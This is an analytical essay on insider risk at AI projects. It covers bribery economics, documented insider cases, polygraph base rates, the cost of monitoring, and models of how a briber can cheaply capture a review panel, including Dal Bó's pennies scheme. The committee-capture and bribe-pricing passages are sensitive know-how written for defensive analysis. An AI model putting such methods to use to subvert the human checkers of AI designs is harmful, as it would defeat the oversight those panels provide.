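Blood donation is the most famous example. The sociologist Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying donors would put off the generous ones, but later field evidence mostly contradicts him. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed 19 incentives in *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (2013) and found that 18 increased donations. Overall, payment sometimes weakens motivation, and small payments seem most likely to do so. None of these studies measured whether paid volunteers are easier to bribe.

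In the formula, a stipend of $10,000 a year for ten years adds $100,000 to R, which raises the price of a bribe by $20,000 at q = 0.2. If the stipend also made the volunteer feel like a hired hand and lowered m by more than 7%, the price of a bribe would fall overall. At q = 0.02, a drop in m of less than 1% would be enough. A token stipend is therefore a poor defence against bribery, though there may be other good reasons to offer one, such as attracting people who can't afford to work for nothing.

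People who choose public-spirited work also may not be more honest to begin with. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang had Indian students roll dice in private and report the results for money. Students whose reports were suspiciously lucky were more likely to want a government job. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found the opposite with a similar game in Denmark, described in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019). The dishonest Danish students preferred better-paid private work, and the results suggested that higher public salaries would attract more of them to public jobs.

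A plausible explanation is that government jobs offer more opportunities for graft in India than in Denmark. If so, low pay filters out greedy applicants only when the job offers no other way to get rich. Someone in an unpaid post with access to a secret worth millions could get rich by selling it, and a project that accepts any willing volunteer should expect some of them to know this.

### Documented offers

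The cases below come from companies, prosecutors and, for CrowdStrike's price, the hackers themselves.

| Target | Offer | What the briber wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter staff, 2014–15 | A luxury watch and at least $300,000 to one manager | Information on critics of the Saudi government | Staff looked up private data |
| Tesla employee, 2020 | Up to $1 million | Malware on the company's network | The employee reported the offer |
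| Coinbase's outside support staff, 2025 | $200 a photograph, according to a lawsuit | Customer records | Thieves got data on almost 70,000 customers |
| Worker at C&M Software, Brazil, 2025 | Under $3,000 | A login to systems that connect banks | Thieves took more than $100 million |
| CrowdStrike employee, 2025 | $25,000 | Access to the security firm's network | The firm dismissed the employee and denied any breach |

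The Tesla offer is the largest and the only one that the target is known to have refused. A Russian visitor, Egor Kriuchkov, offered an acquaintance at the company's Nevada factory $500,000, later $1 million, to put malware on its network so that his associates could steal data and hold it to ransom. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and agents listened in on later meetings. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty and served about ten months, a short enough sentence that the law does not do much to discourage recruiters from trying.

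At Coinbase, criminals went instead to support workers overseas, whose R was very small. For somebody earning a few hundred dollars a month, $200 for a photograph of a screen is a lot of money. The thieves demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, offered the same sum as a reward for information, and estimated that the affair would cost it between $180 million and $400 million. In the Brazilian case, the bribe was even smaller relative to the loss. The bribe needed depends on the insider's circumstances and hardly at all on the secret's value, so a company that counts only its highly paid engineers as insiders may overlook the people a criminal would approach first.

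The Twitter case fits the formula less well, because there was no single offer to accept or refuse. Ahmad Abouammo, who handled relations with prominent users in the Middle East, got to know a Saudi official, received the watch and looked up account information, and much of the money arrived later. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors say a colleague, the engineer Ali Alzabarah, looked at the data of more than 6,000 accounts before fleeing to Saudi Arabia. Someone who would have refused $300,000 on the first day may accept a gift and then find it awkward to report a friend who could report them in return.

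These cases show that a $3,000 bribe can be enough and that a $1 million offer can fail, but they are poor evidence of how often insiders accept. Companies have good reason to publicise an employee who turned down $1 million, and undiscovered bribes go unrecorded.

A government can also pay far more than any of these sums. Gekker and colleagues observe that AI companies face state threats that no company can handle alone. A frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so even a $10 million bribe for its weights would be far cheaper than training one.

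### Why people spy

Spies are the best-studied people who betrayed a serious trust. Herbig and Wiskoff analysed a database of American spies and found that money was the most common motive and that about two thirds had volunteered rather than been recruited. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer in debt, approached the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 and eventually received more than $2.5 million. Becker and Stigler's formula describes an insider who waits for an offer, but a project also has to worry about insiders who look for a buyer.

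Money has since become less important. Herbig's 2008 update, *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, found that about 80% of those who began spying after 1990 received no payment. Some were caught before they could be paid, but many acted out of loyalty to another country or cause. Ana Montes, an American military intelligence analyst, spied for Cuba for about sixteen years because she objected to American policy, and took little more than expenses.

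For someone like Montes, m is negative. She wanted to spy, and would have needed a reason not to. Theodore Hall, one of the spies at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the atomic bomb because he thought an American monopoly on it would be dangerous. Thoughtful people today openly make the same argument about AI.

This is a problem for the idea of recruiting volunteers for their convictions. Someone who deeply wants AI to benefit everyone should be very hard to bribe into approving a design that benefits a few, but might hand over the project's secrets for nothing after deciding that its leaders could not be trusted with them. Paying such people more would not do much to prevent these leaks.

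Resentment lowers m in the formula, and it can do so without any change in pay. In the late 1980s, American officials interviewed imprisoned spies for a study called Project Slammer. Many of the spies saw themselves as special and badly treated, and had found ways to believe that spying did not make them bad people. Similarly, a researcher whose warnings the company has ignored may come to feel that betraying it is fair.

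Coercion is rare in the American record. It requires leverage over the person, and most Americans with clearances had no family within reach of the KGB. This record may be a poor guide to AI companies, which recruit from all over the world and employ many people with relatives under governments that could threaten them. A threat costs the attacker very little, and the employee's salary does not protect against it, because the employee is weighing a relative's safety rather than a sum of money.

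### The record at AI companies

The clearest case so far is Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers. He started copying them in May 2022. Soon afterwards a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, and he later founded his own company. Google did not discover the copying until late 2023. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Nobody appears to have paid him for the files themselves, but they were useful to the career he hoped for next. A model of bribery that includes only cash would leave out this motive.

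xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a related accusation in August 2025, when it sued a former engineer. It alleged that the engineer had sold about $7 million of its shares, accepted a job at OpenAI and copied confidential files on the way out. These are one side's claims in a civil suit. If they are true, they illustrate a weakness of shares as a bond, which is that they stop working once the employee has sold them.

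Rivals seldom need to break the law to learn a project's methods, because they can hire its staff. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, a figure Meta's executives called exaggerated. The New York Times reported soon afterwards that Meta had hired a 24-year-old researcher for about $250 million over four years. California law generally lets employees leave for a competitor. They may not take files or disclose trade secrets, but they will still remember which experiments fail. For a lawful job offer, q and S are close to zero and m is small, so a rival company has little reason to bribe someone for what it can get by hiring them. Bribery is a greater danger for things that people can't memorize, such as weights, or can't legally sell, such as an approval.

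In its securities filing, Anthropic warns investors about two other routes to insider betrayal. The company expects to go on being "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", as Constantin reports. It also says that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure staff after they join. Someone who joins under a false identity has already decided to betray the company before starting work, so no one needs to bribe them or wear down their loyalty. The warning is not a count of incidents, and companies going public have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of.

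The OpenAI recorder case is the most recent and is easy to over-interpret. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the engineer had worked there since July 2025 and had no authority to enter the executive conference room. Staff found the device on 30 September, about two days after it was installed. The engineer is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, not with bribery, espionage or theft. ABC News reported that OpenAI saw no sign that the engineer had improperly obtained weights, source code or customer data. The complaint does not explain what the recordings were for.

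Prosecutors have also alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family was recruiting the engineer for a job on an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). They raised this to argue that the engineer might flee. Recruiting someone for a job is not bribery, and the allegation doesn't show that anyone commissioned a recording.

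The judge first ordered the engineer held, then on 24 November allowed release on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that, according to the defence, prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. They have since asked the court to revoke the release, with a hearing set for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

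## How well trustworthy people can be picked out and watched

Employers can't see what it would take to make someone betray a project, so they look for facts that often go with betrayal, such as debts or lies on an application. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) sort employers' methods into three groups: pre-trust measures, used before a person gets access; in-trust measures, which continue for as long as the person has it; and foundations, such as governance and workplace culture, which support both. Martin once ran the British agency that advises on protective security, and he and Mercer call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy". Practitioners still struggle to find reliable signs that someone is about to betray their employer.

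### What each step can show

An identity check confirms that applicants are who they claim to be, but it doesn't reveal their loyalties. It can also fail when hiring is remote. Gekker and colleagues report that North Koreans have obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. Some ran "laptop farms", where an employer's computers sit in the United States while somebody abroad operates them. Requiring new staff to turn up in person would stop much of this.

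Ordinary commercial background checks typically cover only criminal records and previous jobs. An American security clearance investigation also examines finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, which is much closer to what a foreign recruiter would look for. A false answer can have legal consequences. But most known insiders became disloyal after they joined, according to Martin and Mercer, so there was often nothing to find beforehand. Theodore Hall was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos, so there was very little in his past to investigate.

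Interviews with applicants and people who know them can reveal grievances, money troubles and contradictions. Psychological tests add a little. Martin and Mercer report that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with a slightly higher risk of betrayal, but most people with these traits never betray anyone.

Continuing review repeats the checks to catch changes. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of less than $70,000, and a routine look at his finances should have raised questions at once. A similar look at Ana Montes's finances would have found nothing, because she did not spy for money.

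Organisations monitor behaviour at work through confidential channels where colleagues can report concerns and software that looks for unusual downloads. This can catch someone copying files, but not someone describing a method to a friend. It also works badly on people who misuse only the access their job requires. Martin and Mercer warn that staff often keep old permissions when they change roles, which gives them wider access than anyone intended. They add that organisations tend to treat a lack of detected insiders as proof that there are none.

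### Ten spies among ten thousand

Even a fairly accurate test does badly when nearly everyone who takes it is honest. The best-known example is in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the machine that infers lying from heart rate and other bodily responses. The committee imagined giving 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, a test more accurate than it thought the polygraph could be. Examiners can set the test to catch most spies or to spare most innocent people.

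| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. If b is the share of spies in the group, s the share of spies who fail and f the share of innocent people who fail, the chance that someone who fails is a spy is

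sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

At the strict setting, screening flags 80% of spies and 16% of innocent people. If one person in 1,000 is a spy, about 0.5% of those flagged are spies, or one spy for every 200 innocent people under suspicion.

The size of the group doesn't appear in the formula, so the odds that a flagged person is a spy are no better in a small project, though the list of suspects is shorter. If 200 people know a company's methods, the strict test would flag about 32 innocent ones. Investigators could look into 32 people properly, but not 1,598. At one spy per thousand, though, there would probably be no spy among the 200, and the company would have wrongly put about a sixth of its most valuable staff under suspicion.

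Someone whose heart races from nerves during one test will probably react the same way in a second, so testing everyone twice would help less than if the errors were independent. With independent errors, about six spies and 256 innocent people would fail both times. Doctors can use weak screening tests because they have better tests for following up, but the National Research Council found no such follow-up test for the polygraph.

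Real polygraph screening is harder than the example. The committee based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies of specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, where the question is clear. But screening relies on vague questions, such as whether a person has ever revealed secrets to anyone unauthorised. Spies can also train to control their responses. Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was spying.

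The committee thought that polygraphs might still deter spies and prompt confessions, because people believe they work. But it found no evidence that polygraphs draw out more confessions than a dummy machine would. It worried more that officials might become overconfident and relax other precautions around people who had passed. In the table, between two and eight of the people who pass are spies.

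A weak test is more useful on people who are already under suspicion. If one in five suspects were a spy, a suspect who failed the strict test would have a 56% chance of being one. This supports the suggestion in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) that lie detection can serve as a weak signal to prompt further investigation.

### Lie detection with AI

Elithrion hoped in 2013 that lie detection would improve before anyone needed it. The AI methods tried so far are far from accurate enough for screening. A project at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development built a classifier that was right 67% of the time, while people were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. If the classifier erred equally often on truths and lies, then among the committee's 10,000 employees it would catch about seven spies and accuse almost 3,300 innocent people. The strict polygraph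 would catch more spies and accuse fewer innocent people.

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues tested how people use such a tool. Most of the 2,040 American participants were reluctant to consult it, according to UA Ruhr, but those who did mostly followed its advice, even when that meant calling someone a liar. A security team that buys a lie detector has already chosen to consult it, so it may well trust it too much.

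General-purpose AI models have done worse. In *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, the AI's best accuracy was 57.5%, on statements about feelings towards friends. In interrogations about cheating, it judged more than three quarters of the interviewees to be lying. It scored below chance on interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistic, presumably because it accused so many honest people. The researchers advise against using certain language models to detect lies.

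### The price of recording everyone

Recording researchers avoids having to judge what they are thinking. To estimate the cost of the hundred-volunteer scheme in *The Need for Human Friendliness*, suppose the project records each researcher for 50 hours a week and three randomly chosen volunteers listen to every hour.

| Researchers | Hours recorded a week | Hours of listening a week | Share for each of 100 volunteers | Volunteers needed at 10 hours each |
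|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 1,500 | 15 hours | 150 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 7,500 | 75 hours | 750 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 hours | 3,000 |

A hundred volunteers could just about monitor a project of ten researchers. With 200 researchers, each volunteer would have to listen for 300 hours a week, which is impossible because a week has only 168 hours. These figures cover only working hours, so they leave out conversations that plotters could have in the evening.

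Every volunteer is also another insider who could leak secrets. With ten researchers and the leak rate estimated for Los Alamos, the chance of a leak within five years is about 2%. Adding a hundred volunteers raises it to 19%, even if they are as discreet as the staff of that guarded wartime laboratory. With 200 researchers and 3,000 volunteers, a leak is almost certain.

Each volunteer would hear only a small part of the whole, about 3% in the ten-person project. Choosing listeners at random makes them harder to bribe, but it also means each one hears something from every part of the work, which undoes the protection that compartments provide.

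The volunteers might not notice much in return. The late edit that Elithrion feared would be a few lines on a screen, and only someone with a good checker's skills would recognise it. False alarms would also be common. Suppose one hour in 10,000 contains something incriminating, and listeners wrongly flag 1% of the rest. Ten researchers produce about 25,000 hours of recordings a year, so there would be about 250 false warnings and at most two or three real ones.

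Recording people helps more against a conspiracy, whose members have to talk to each other, than against a single deceiver, who never needs to say anything incriminating. But conspirators may talk where there are no microphones, and wartime eavesdropping caught none of the spies at Los Alamos.

The project could reduce the work by keeping the recordings sealed and reviewing only a random sample. If a plot needed twenty incriminating conversations in the recorded rooms, listening to 5% of the hours would give a 64% chance of hearing at least one of them. For ten researchers, that is 25 hours of listening a week, which three volunteers could do. The sealed archive would still attract thieves, and California law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it.

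Scher describes two other ways to watch researchers in a study of how governments could enforce an international halt to some AI research. One is monitoring software on work devices, overseen by outside inspectors, with automated analysis to protect privacy. The other is full-time auditors inside the company, modelled on the resident inspectors that American regulators have stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978. A few vetted professionals who understand the work seem a much better choice than a hundred volunteers who may not understand it.

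### Personnel security at AI companies

AI companies have turned to people who did this work for governments. Constantin reports that in August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent almost 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA. Last year Anthropic set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. Anthropic also has its own "internal risk" staff, and says it vets employees strictly and monitors insider risk.

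These appointments show that the companies take the threat seriously, but not how well their vetting works. Anthropic gave more information in its February 2026 risk report, quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). The company said its security standard at the time did not cover "sophisticated insiders", because stopping them would require further investment.

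*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed public plan for doing better. It aims at the highest of RAND's five security levels. Contributors included security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, though they did not necessarily endorse it. The draft gives every job one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire for American security clearances. For jobs at the top two levels, applicants and their referees are also interviewed. Staff at the third sensitivity level and above must report foreign contacts, and those at the fourth and above must also give notice of travel. In the most secure areas, two authorised people must be present at all times.

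The company would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 at the highest. Someone who became disloyal the day after a review would have at least a year before the next one, unless monitoring raised an alarm first. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is "inherently limited" and leave open whether it can ever be enough without government help.

### Legal limits on private checks

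An AI company can't get security clearances for its staff on its own. A government agency has to sponsor each applicant, who must need classified information for official duties, according to a RAND guide. Federal law has also barred most private employers from screening staff with lie detectors since 1988, so most of the polygraph debate has little practical relevance to a company without a government role. Employers may consider criminal records, but not in a discriminatory way, and must follow federal rules when they hire a firm to run the checks, according to ACC Docket's *How Employers Can Mitigate Insider Threats*.

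California, where most frontier AI companies have their headquarters, also requires an employer that commissions an investigative report on someone to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get written consent and let the person request a copy. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all. The rules let honest applicants correct errors, but would also show a spy what the company had found.

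A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told American security agencies to offer AI companies help, which could include vetting. The government could then keep sensitive findings to itself and send the company only a recommendation. That would ease the legal problem, but the company would have to accept a recommendation it could not check, and the government would gain influence over who builds frontier AI.

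Governments may also use cruder tests, such as nationality. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person to use two of Anthropic's models. Until it lifted the order on 30 June, even Anthropic's foreign employees had no access. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to a 2023 estimate that Just Security cites, so a ban by nationality would exclude a large part of the workforce. It would not have excluded Ames and Montes, who were American. Just Security recommends looking at conduct instead, such as regular travel to certain countries or business ties there, with closer scrutiny for people who have more dangerous access.

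### Confidential reports to regulators

Outsiders can't judge this vetting without seeing the results. California and New York require frontier developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, and Delaney and colleagues propose what those reports should contain. They suggest putting the evidence on insiders in a confidential annex, because a public account of a company's monitoring would help insiders avoid it.

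The annex would summarise background checks for high-risk roles, breaches of security rules and how many people the company had flagged as a concern. It would describe how the company monitors access and what happened when testers acted as malicious insiders. It would also give the approximate number of people at each level of access, including those who can copy the weights or use versions of a model with weaker safeguards.

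Delaney and colleagues count a low number of flagged people as evidence of safety. That is risky because a test can flag few people by missing most of the spies. In the polygraph example, the lenient setting flags only 41 people and misses eight of the ten spies. Regulators could learn more by asking how many of the testers' simulated betrayals the company caught. The access counts are easier to interpret, and would improve on the rough estimate that "tens to hundreds" of people can copy a frontier model's weights.

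## How many checkers would have to be bribed

No vetting method reliably identifies people who would betray a project, so a panel of checkers has to give the right answer even when some of its members are corrupt. The number of corrupt members it can tolerate depends mainly on its size and its rule for approving a design.

### The chance that enough members are corrupt

Suppose each of n checkers has a chance p of being corrupt, independently of the others, and a design passes if at least k of them approve it. Suppose also that honest checkers always reject a rigged design. The chance that the panel has enough corrupt members to pass one is

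P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i people out of n. Each term is the chance of having exactly i corrupt members.

If each of seven checkers independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all seven are honest is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. That leaves about a 30% chance of at least one corrupt member, but only a 0.4% chance of at least three. A panel of a hundred would almost certainly include at least one corrupt member, but a corrupt majority is practically impossible.

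| Checkers | Majority | At least one corrupt | Majority corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 2 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 7 | 4 | 30% | 0.02% |
| 15 | 8 | 54% | 0.00002% |
| 100 | 51 | 99.4% | Practically zero |

Adding checkers lowers the risk of capture but raises the risk of a leak, because one corrupt member is enough to cause one. Going from one checker to seven cuts the risk of capture from 5% to 0.02%. After that, each new member mostly adds to the risk of a leak.

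The benefit of a larger panel disappears if the number of approvals required doesn't grow with it. If a panel of a hundred still needed only three approvals, corrupt members could pass a rigged design 88% of the time. A larger panel is also riskier when most candidates are corrupt. If p were 60%, going from seven checkers to a hundred would raise the chance of a corrupt majority from 71% to 97%.

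### Majority, supermajority and unanimity

Corrupt members may also want to block a sound design, perhaps on behalf of a rival who gains from the delay. If a design needs k approvals out of n, it takes n − k + 1 members to block it. For seven checkers at 5%, the two risks mirror each other:

| Approvals needed | Corrupt members can pass a rigged design | Corrupt members can block a sound one |
|---|---|---|
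| 1 of 7 | 30% | Under one in a billion |
| 3 of 7 | 0.4% | 0.0006% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 0.4% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.00001% | 4.4% |
| 7 of 7 | Under one in a billion | 30% |

If approval must be unanimous, a briber has to bribe every checker, but one corrupt or mistaken checker can block a sound design. If each honest checker also had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound design, unanimity would block about half of all sound designs, while majority rule would block about one in 400.

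For a dangerous AI, requiring approval from five of seven checkers looks better than requiring a simple majority, because a wrongly approved launch may be impossible to undo, while the project can resubmit a wrongly rejected design. The case for a high threshold is weaker if a careless competitor is about to launch, because then delay is dangerous too.

Honest mistakes also help the briber. If each honest checker had a 40% chance of missing the flaw, four of the seven would approve a rigged design about 35% of the time, mostly without any bribe.

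### When checkers fail together

Readers should be suspicious of a chance as low as 0.00002%, because it depends entirely on the members being independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something compromises the whole panel at once, such as one employer paying them all, one government being able to order them all to approve, or the commander having picked people who owe him favours.

With a 3 of 7 rule, the risk of capture becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.004, or about 1.4%. The 1% chance of a common-cause failure now adds more to the risk than the 0.4% chance of separate corruption. Adding members can't bring the total below 1%, because the common cause would compromise them too.

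Splitting the panel between organisations lowers the risk of capture much more than adding checkers from the same organisation. Suppose four checkers come from one organisation and three from another, each organisation has its own 1% chance of total compromise, and a design needs five approvals. A briber who controls one whole organisation still needs at least one checker from the other, so the risk of capture falls to about 0.2%. Adding 93 checkers to a panel drawn from a single organisation would leave the risk at 1%.

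### The risk of making an offer

A briber doesn't know who is corrupt and has to ask. If each person approached reports the offer with probability 0.3, the chance that nobody reports it after three approaches is 0.7³, or 34%. After 51 approaches, enough for a majority of a hundred checkers, the chance is about 1 in 80 million.

This overestimates the briber's chances because it counts everyone who stays silent as a success. Suppose instead that 20% accept, 30% report the offer, and 50% refuse and say nothing. Of those who either accept or report, 40% accept (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3)). A briber who needs one insider to leak a secret then has a 40% chance of succeeding before anyone reports the offer. One who needs three has at most a 6.4% chance (0.4³), and one who needs four has less than a 3% chance.

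Nobody has measured the 0.3. A careful briber would lower it by approaching people in debt first, or by starting with gifts and favours instead of an open offer. The project can raise it by sending fake offers, as some police forces do to test their officers. A checker who can't tell a real bribe from a test has a good reason to report both. Checkers also need someone outside the project to report to, because a report is useless if it goes to the briber.

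### Buying a committee for almost nothing

Buying a committee can cost almost nothing, as the economist Ernesto Dal Bó showed in *Bribing Voters* (2004), even though the calculations above suggest that it costs at least as much as buying each of the votes needed to win.

In his example, three neighbours jointly own a green space. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and build on it, and each neighbour would then lose enjoyment worth θ. The sale needs two of the three votes. The developer offers each neighbour a penny to vote yes, plus θ if that vote is decisive.

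If the other two vote the same way, a neighbour's vote can't change the result, so she may as well take the penny for voting yes. If they split, her vote decides the result, but the developer will compensate her in full. Voting yes is better in every case, so all three do it. Since the vote is 3 to 0, nobody was decisive, and the developer gets the land for three pennies.

The trick works on a committee of any size under any voting rule short of unanimity. Under unanimity, every yes vote is decisive, so the briber has to pay everyone in full. Discussion doesn't protect the members unless they can make binding agreements, because each still does better by taking the bribe.

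The scheme works less well the more people mind casting a dishonest vote, whatever the outcome. Suppose each of seven checkers would give up $1 million to prevent a rigged design's approval, and $300,000 to avoid personally voting for it. Buying four votes outright costs 4 × $1.3 million, or $5.2 million. Under Dal Bó's scheme, the briber offers five checkers, one more than a majority, slightly over $300,000 each, plus an extra $1 million if their vote is decisive. With five votes bought, no single vote is decisive, so the briber pays only about $1.5 million in total.

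Caring a great deal about how AI turns out doesn't protect a panel of committed volunteers against this kind of bribe, because the bribe works by making each checker's vote seem irrelevant to the outcome. A checker who would be ashamed to sign a false report is much harder to bribe, even if the design will pass anyway.

Dal Bó examined several defences:

- **Secret votes.** A briber who can't see how members voted can't reward a decisive vote. The briber then has to compensate a bare majority for the outcome itself.
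- **Public votes.** These raise the cost of voting the wrong way for anyone with a reputation to lose. Dal Bó concludes that secrecy is better when members mainly care about the outcome, and publicity when they mainly care about how they are seen to vote.
- **A right to demand unanimity.** The members hear the offers, then vote secretly on whether to change the rule. If any one of them can force the change, capture pays only when the briber gains more than all the members together would lose.

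Publicity is probably better for AI checkers, since outsiders have little to judge by except each checker's signed reasons. The right to demand unanimity also brings back the problem that a single member can block everything.

### How the price grows with the panel

Dal Bó's offers are complicated and may be hard for a briber to explain secretly. In *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) allow only simple bribes, which a member gets for voting yes regardless of how the others vote. In their model, nobody knows exactly how much the other members dislike the proposal.

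In their three-member example, two votes are enough, and each member's dislike is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. To be certain of success by bribing only two members, the briber has to pay each 1, for a total of 2. Bribing all three is cheaper. A member accepts a bribe if it exceeds their dislike times the chance that their vote is decisive. If members accept whenever their dislike is below a cutoff v, that chance is 2v(1 − v), because exactly one of the other two must vote yes. For a member at the cutoff, dislike times this chance is 2v²(1 − v), which is at most 8/27, reached at v = 2/3. A bribe slightly above 8/27 therefore wins over all three members, for a total of about 0.89.

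In general, the cheapest plan bribes at least about 50% more members than the threshold requires, or everyone if the committee is too small for that. The more widely the members' dislike varies, the more of them it pays to bribe. With seven checkers whose dislike varies as in the example, it is cheapest to bribe all seven, and their formula gives the following total costs:

| Approvals needed | Cheapest total bribe |
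|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 1.2 |
| 5 of 7 | 1.6 |
| 6 of 7 | 2.4 |
| 7 of 7 | 7 |

The same formula gives about 4.1 for 51 votes out of a hundred, so a panel fourteen times the size costs only about three and a half times as much to buy. The price rises roughly with the square root of the panel's size, because each member of a large panel is less likely to be decisive and so accepts a smaller bribe. An earlier draft, *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019), concludes that a committee is most expensive to capture when its members are diverse and it requires a demanding majority. Requiring unanimity costs the briber most, but Louis-Sidois and Musolff cite earlier work showing that unanimity makes it harder for members to pool what they know.

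Both models leave out the risk that someone reports the offer, and raising that risk is how a larger group helps most. The cheap schemes save money by approaching more people. If each person has a 30% chance of reporting the offer, the chance that nobody reports it is 24% with four people, 17% with five and 8% with seven. Members also have to trust the briber to keep a promise that no court will enforce, and Louis-Sidois and Musolff's model assumes that the offers are public.

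Lawful favours avoid these problems. Their paper gives the example of a chief executive who wins over board members with small favours, which are enough because the members expect the decision to pass anyway. An AI company could do the same to a panel by letting reviewers know that agreeable ones get more work, and no one would have anything to report.

### Choosing the panel at random and late

A briber can plan around a panel whose members are known months ahead. The project can make this harder by keeping a pool of a hundred qualified people and drawing seven at random just before they are needed. If a majority of four decides, four bribes are enough to control a known panel, but with a random draw they succeed only if all four bribed people are drawn, which has a chance of about one in 112,000.

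| People bribed in a pool of 100 | Chance that they form a majority of the seven | Chance that nobody reports an offer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0009% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.16% | 3% |
| 50 | 50% | About one in 56 million |

The last column assumes that the briber approaches only people who will accept or report, with the same 30% reporting rate.

Random selection also eases the conflict between preventing leaks and preventing capture. When seven checkers are drawn from a pool of a hundred, a briber has to consider the whole pool, but the project has to trust only those seven with the design. This advantage shrinks with use, because past panel members still know what they saw. Ten reviews with fresh panels would create up to 70 insiders.

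The late draw is harder to arrange for an AI design than for a jury. METR's review of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which is long enough for a briber to find out who is on the panel. A project could draw a smaller second panel at the end to repeat a random part of the work. The random numbers should come from a public source that nobody controls, so that whoever runs the draw cannot rig it.

### The keys to the internet's address book

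The best-documented group of trusted volunteers guards a key at the top of the Domain Name System, which turns website names into network addresses. Digital signatures protect the system's answers from forgery, and the chain of signatures leads back to this root key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) manages the key and keeps it in tamper-resistant devices at two secure sites.

Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), activating a device takes three of the seven volunteers, called crypto officers, assigned to its site. Another seven volunteers hold shares of the key that unlocks the backups, and any five of them can rebuild it. The volunteers must come from separate organisations with no ties to the operators of the root zone key. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists all 21 by name and country, with twelve substitutes.

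Trusted community representatives are unpaid, but they undergo background checks and can get travel support. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* puts more weight on integrity and diversity than on technical skill. Officers may have to retire after five years, but at most one reaches mandatory retirement at each ceremony, so they are never all replaced at once.

Publishing the names was controversial at first. After one key holder got press attention in 2010, someone on the network operators' mailing list suggested revoking the role. Someone else argued in reply (NANOG, 2010) that the names have to be public so that anyone can verify that no single organisation holds all the keys, and that seven obscure key holders would be easier targets than seven well-known ones.

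In *My View Of The DNSSEC Root Key Signing Ceremony* (2015), Olaf Kolkman, then one of the officers, describes a ceremony and quotes the design target. Assuming 5% of the participants are dishonest, the chance that conspirators could compromise the key should be less than one in a million. The volunteers alone can't meet that target. With three of seven needed and 5% dishonest, the chance is 0.4%, almost 4,000 times the target.

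Dividing the work provides the rest of the protection. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) assigns the two safes' combinations to different people and requires an administrator and an internal witness to enter the safe room together. If a plot needed four such people as well as three crypto officers, the chance would fall to about one in 43 million. That again assumes the people are independent of one another, but the administrator and internal witness both work for the operator.

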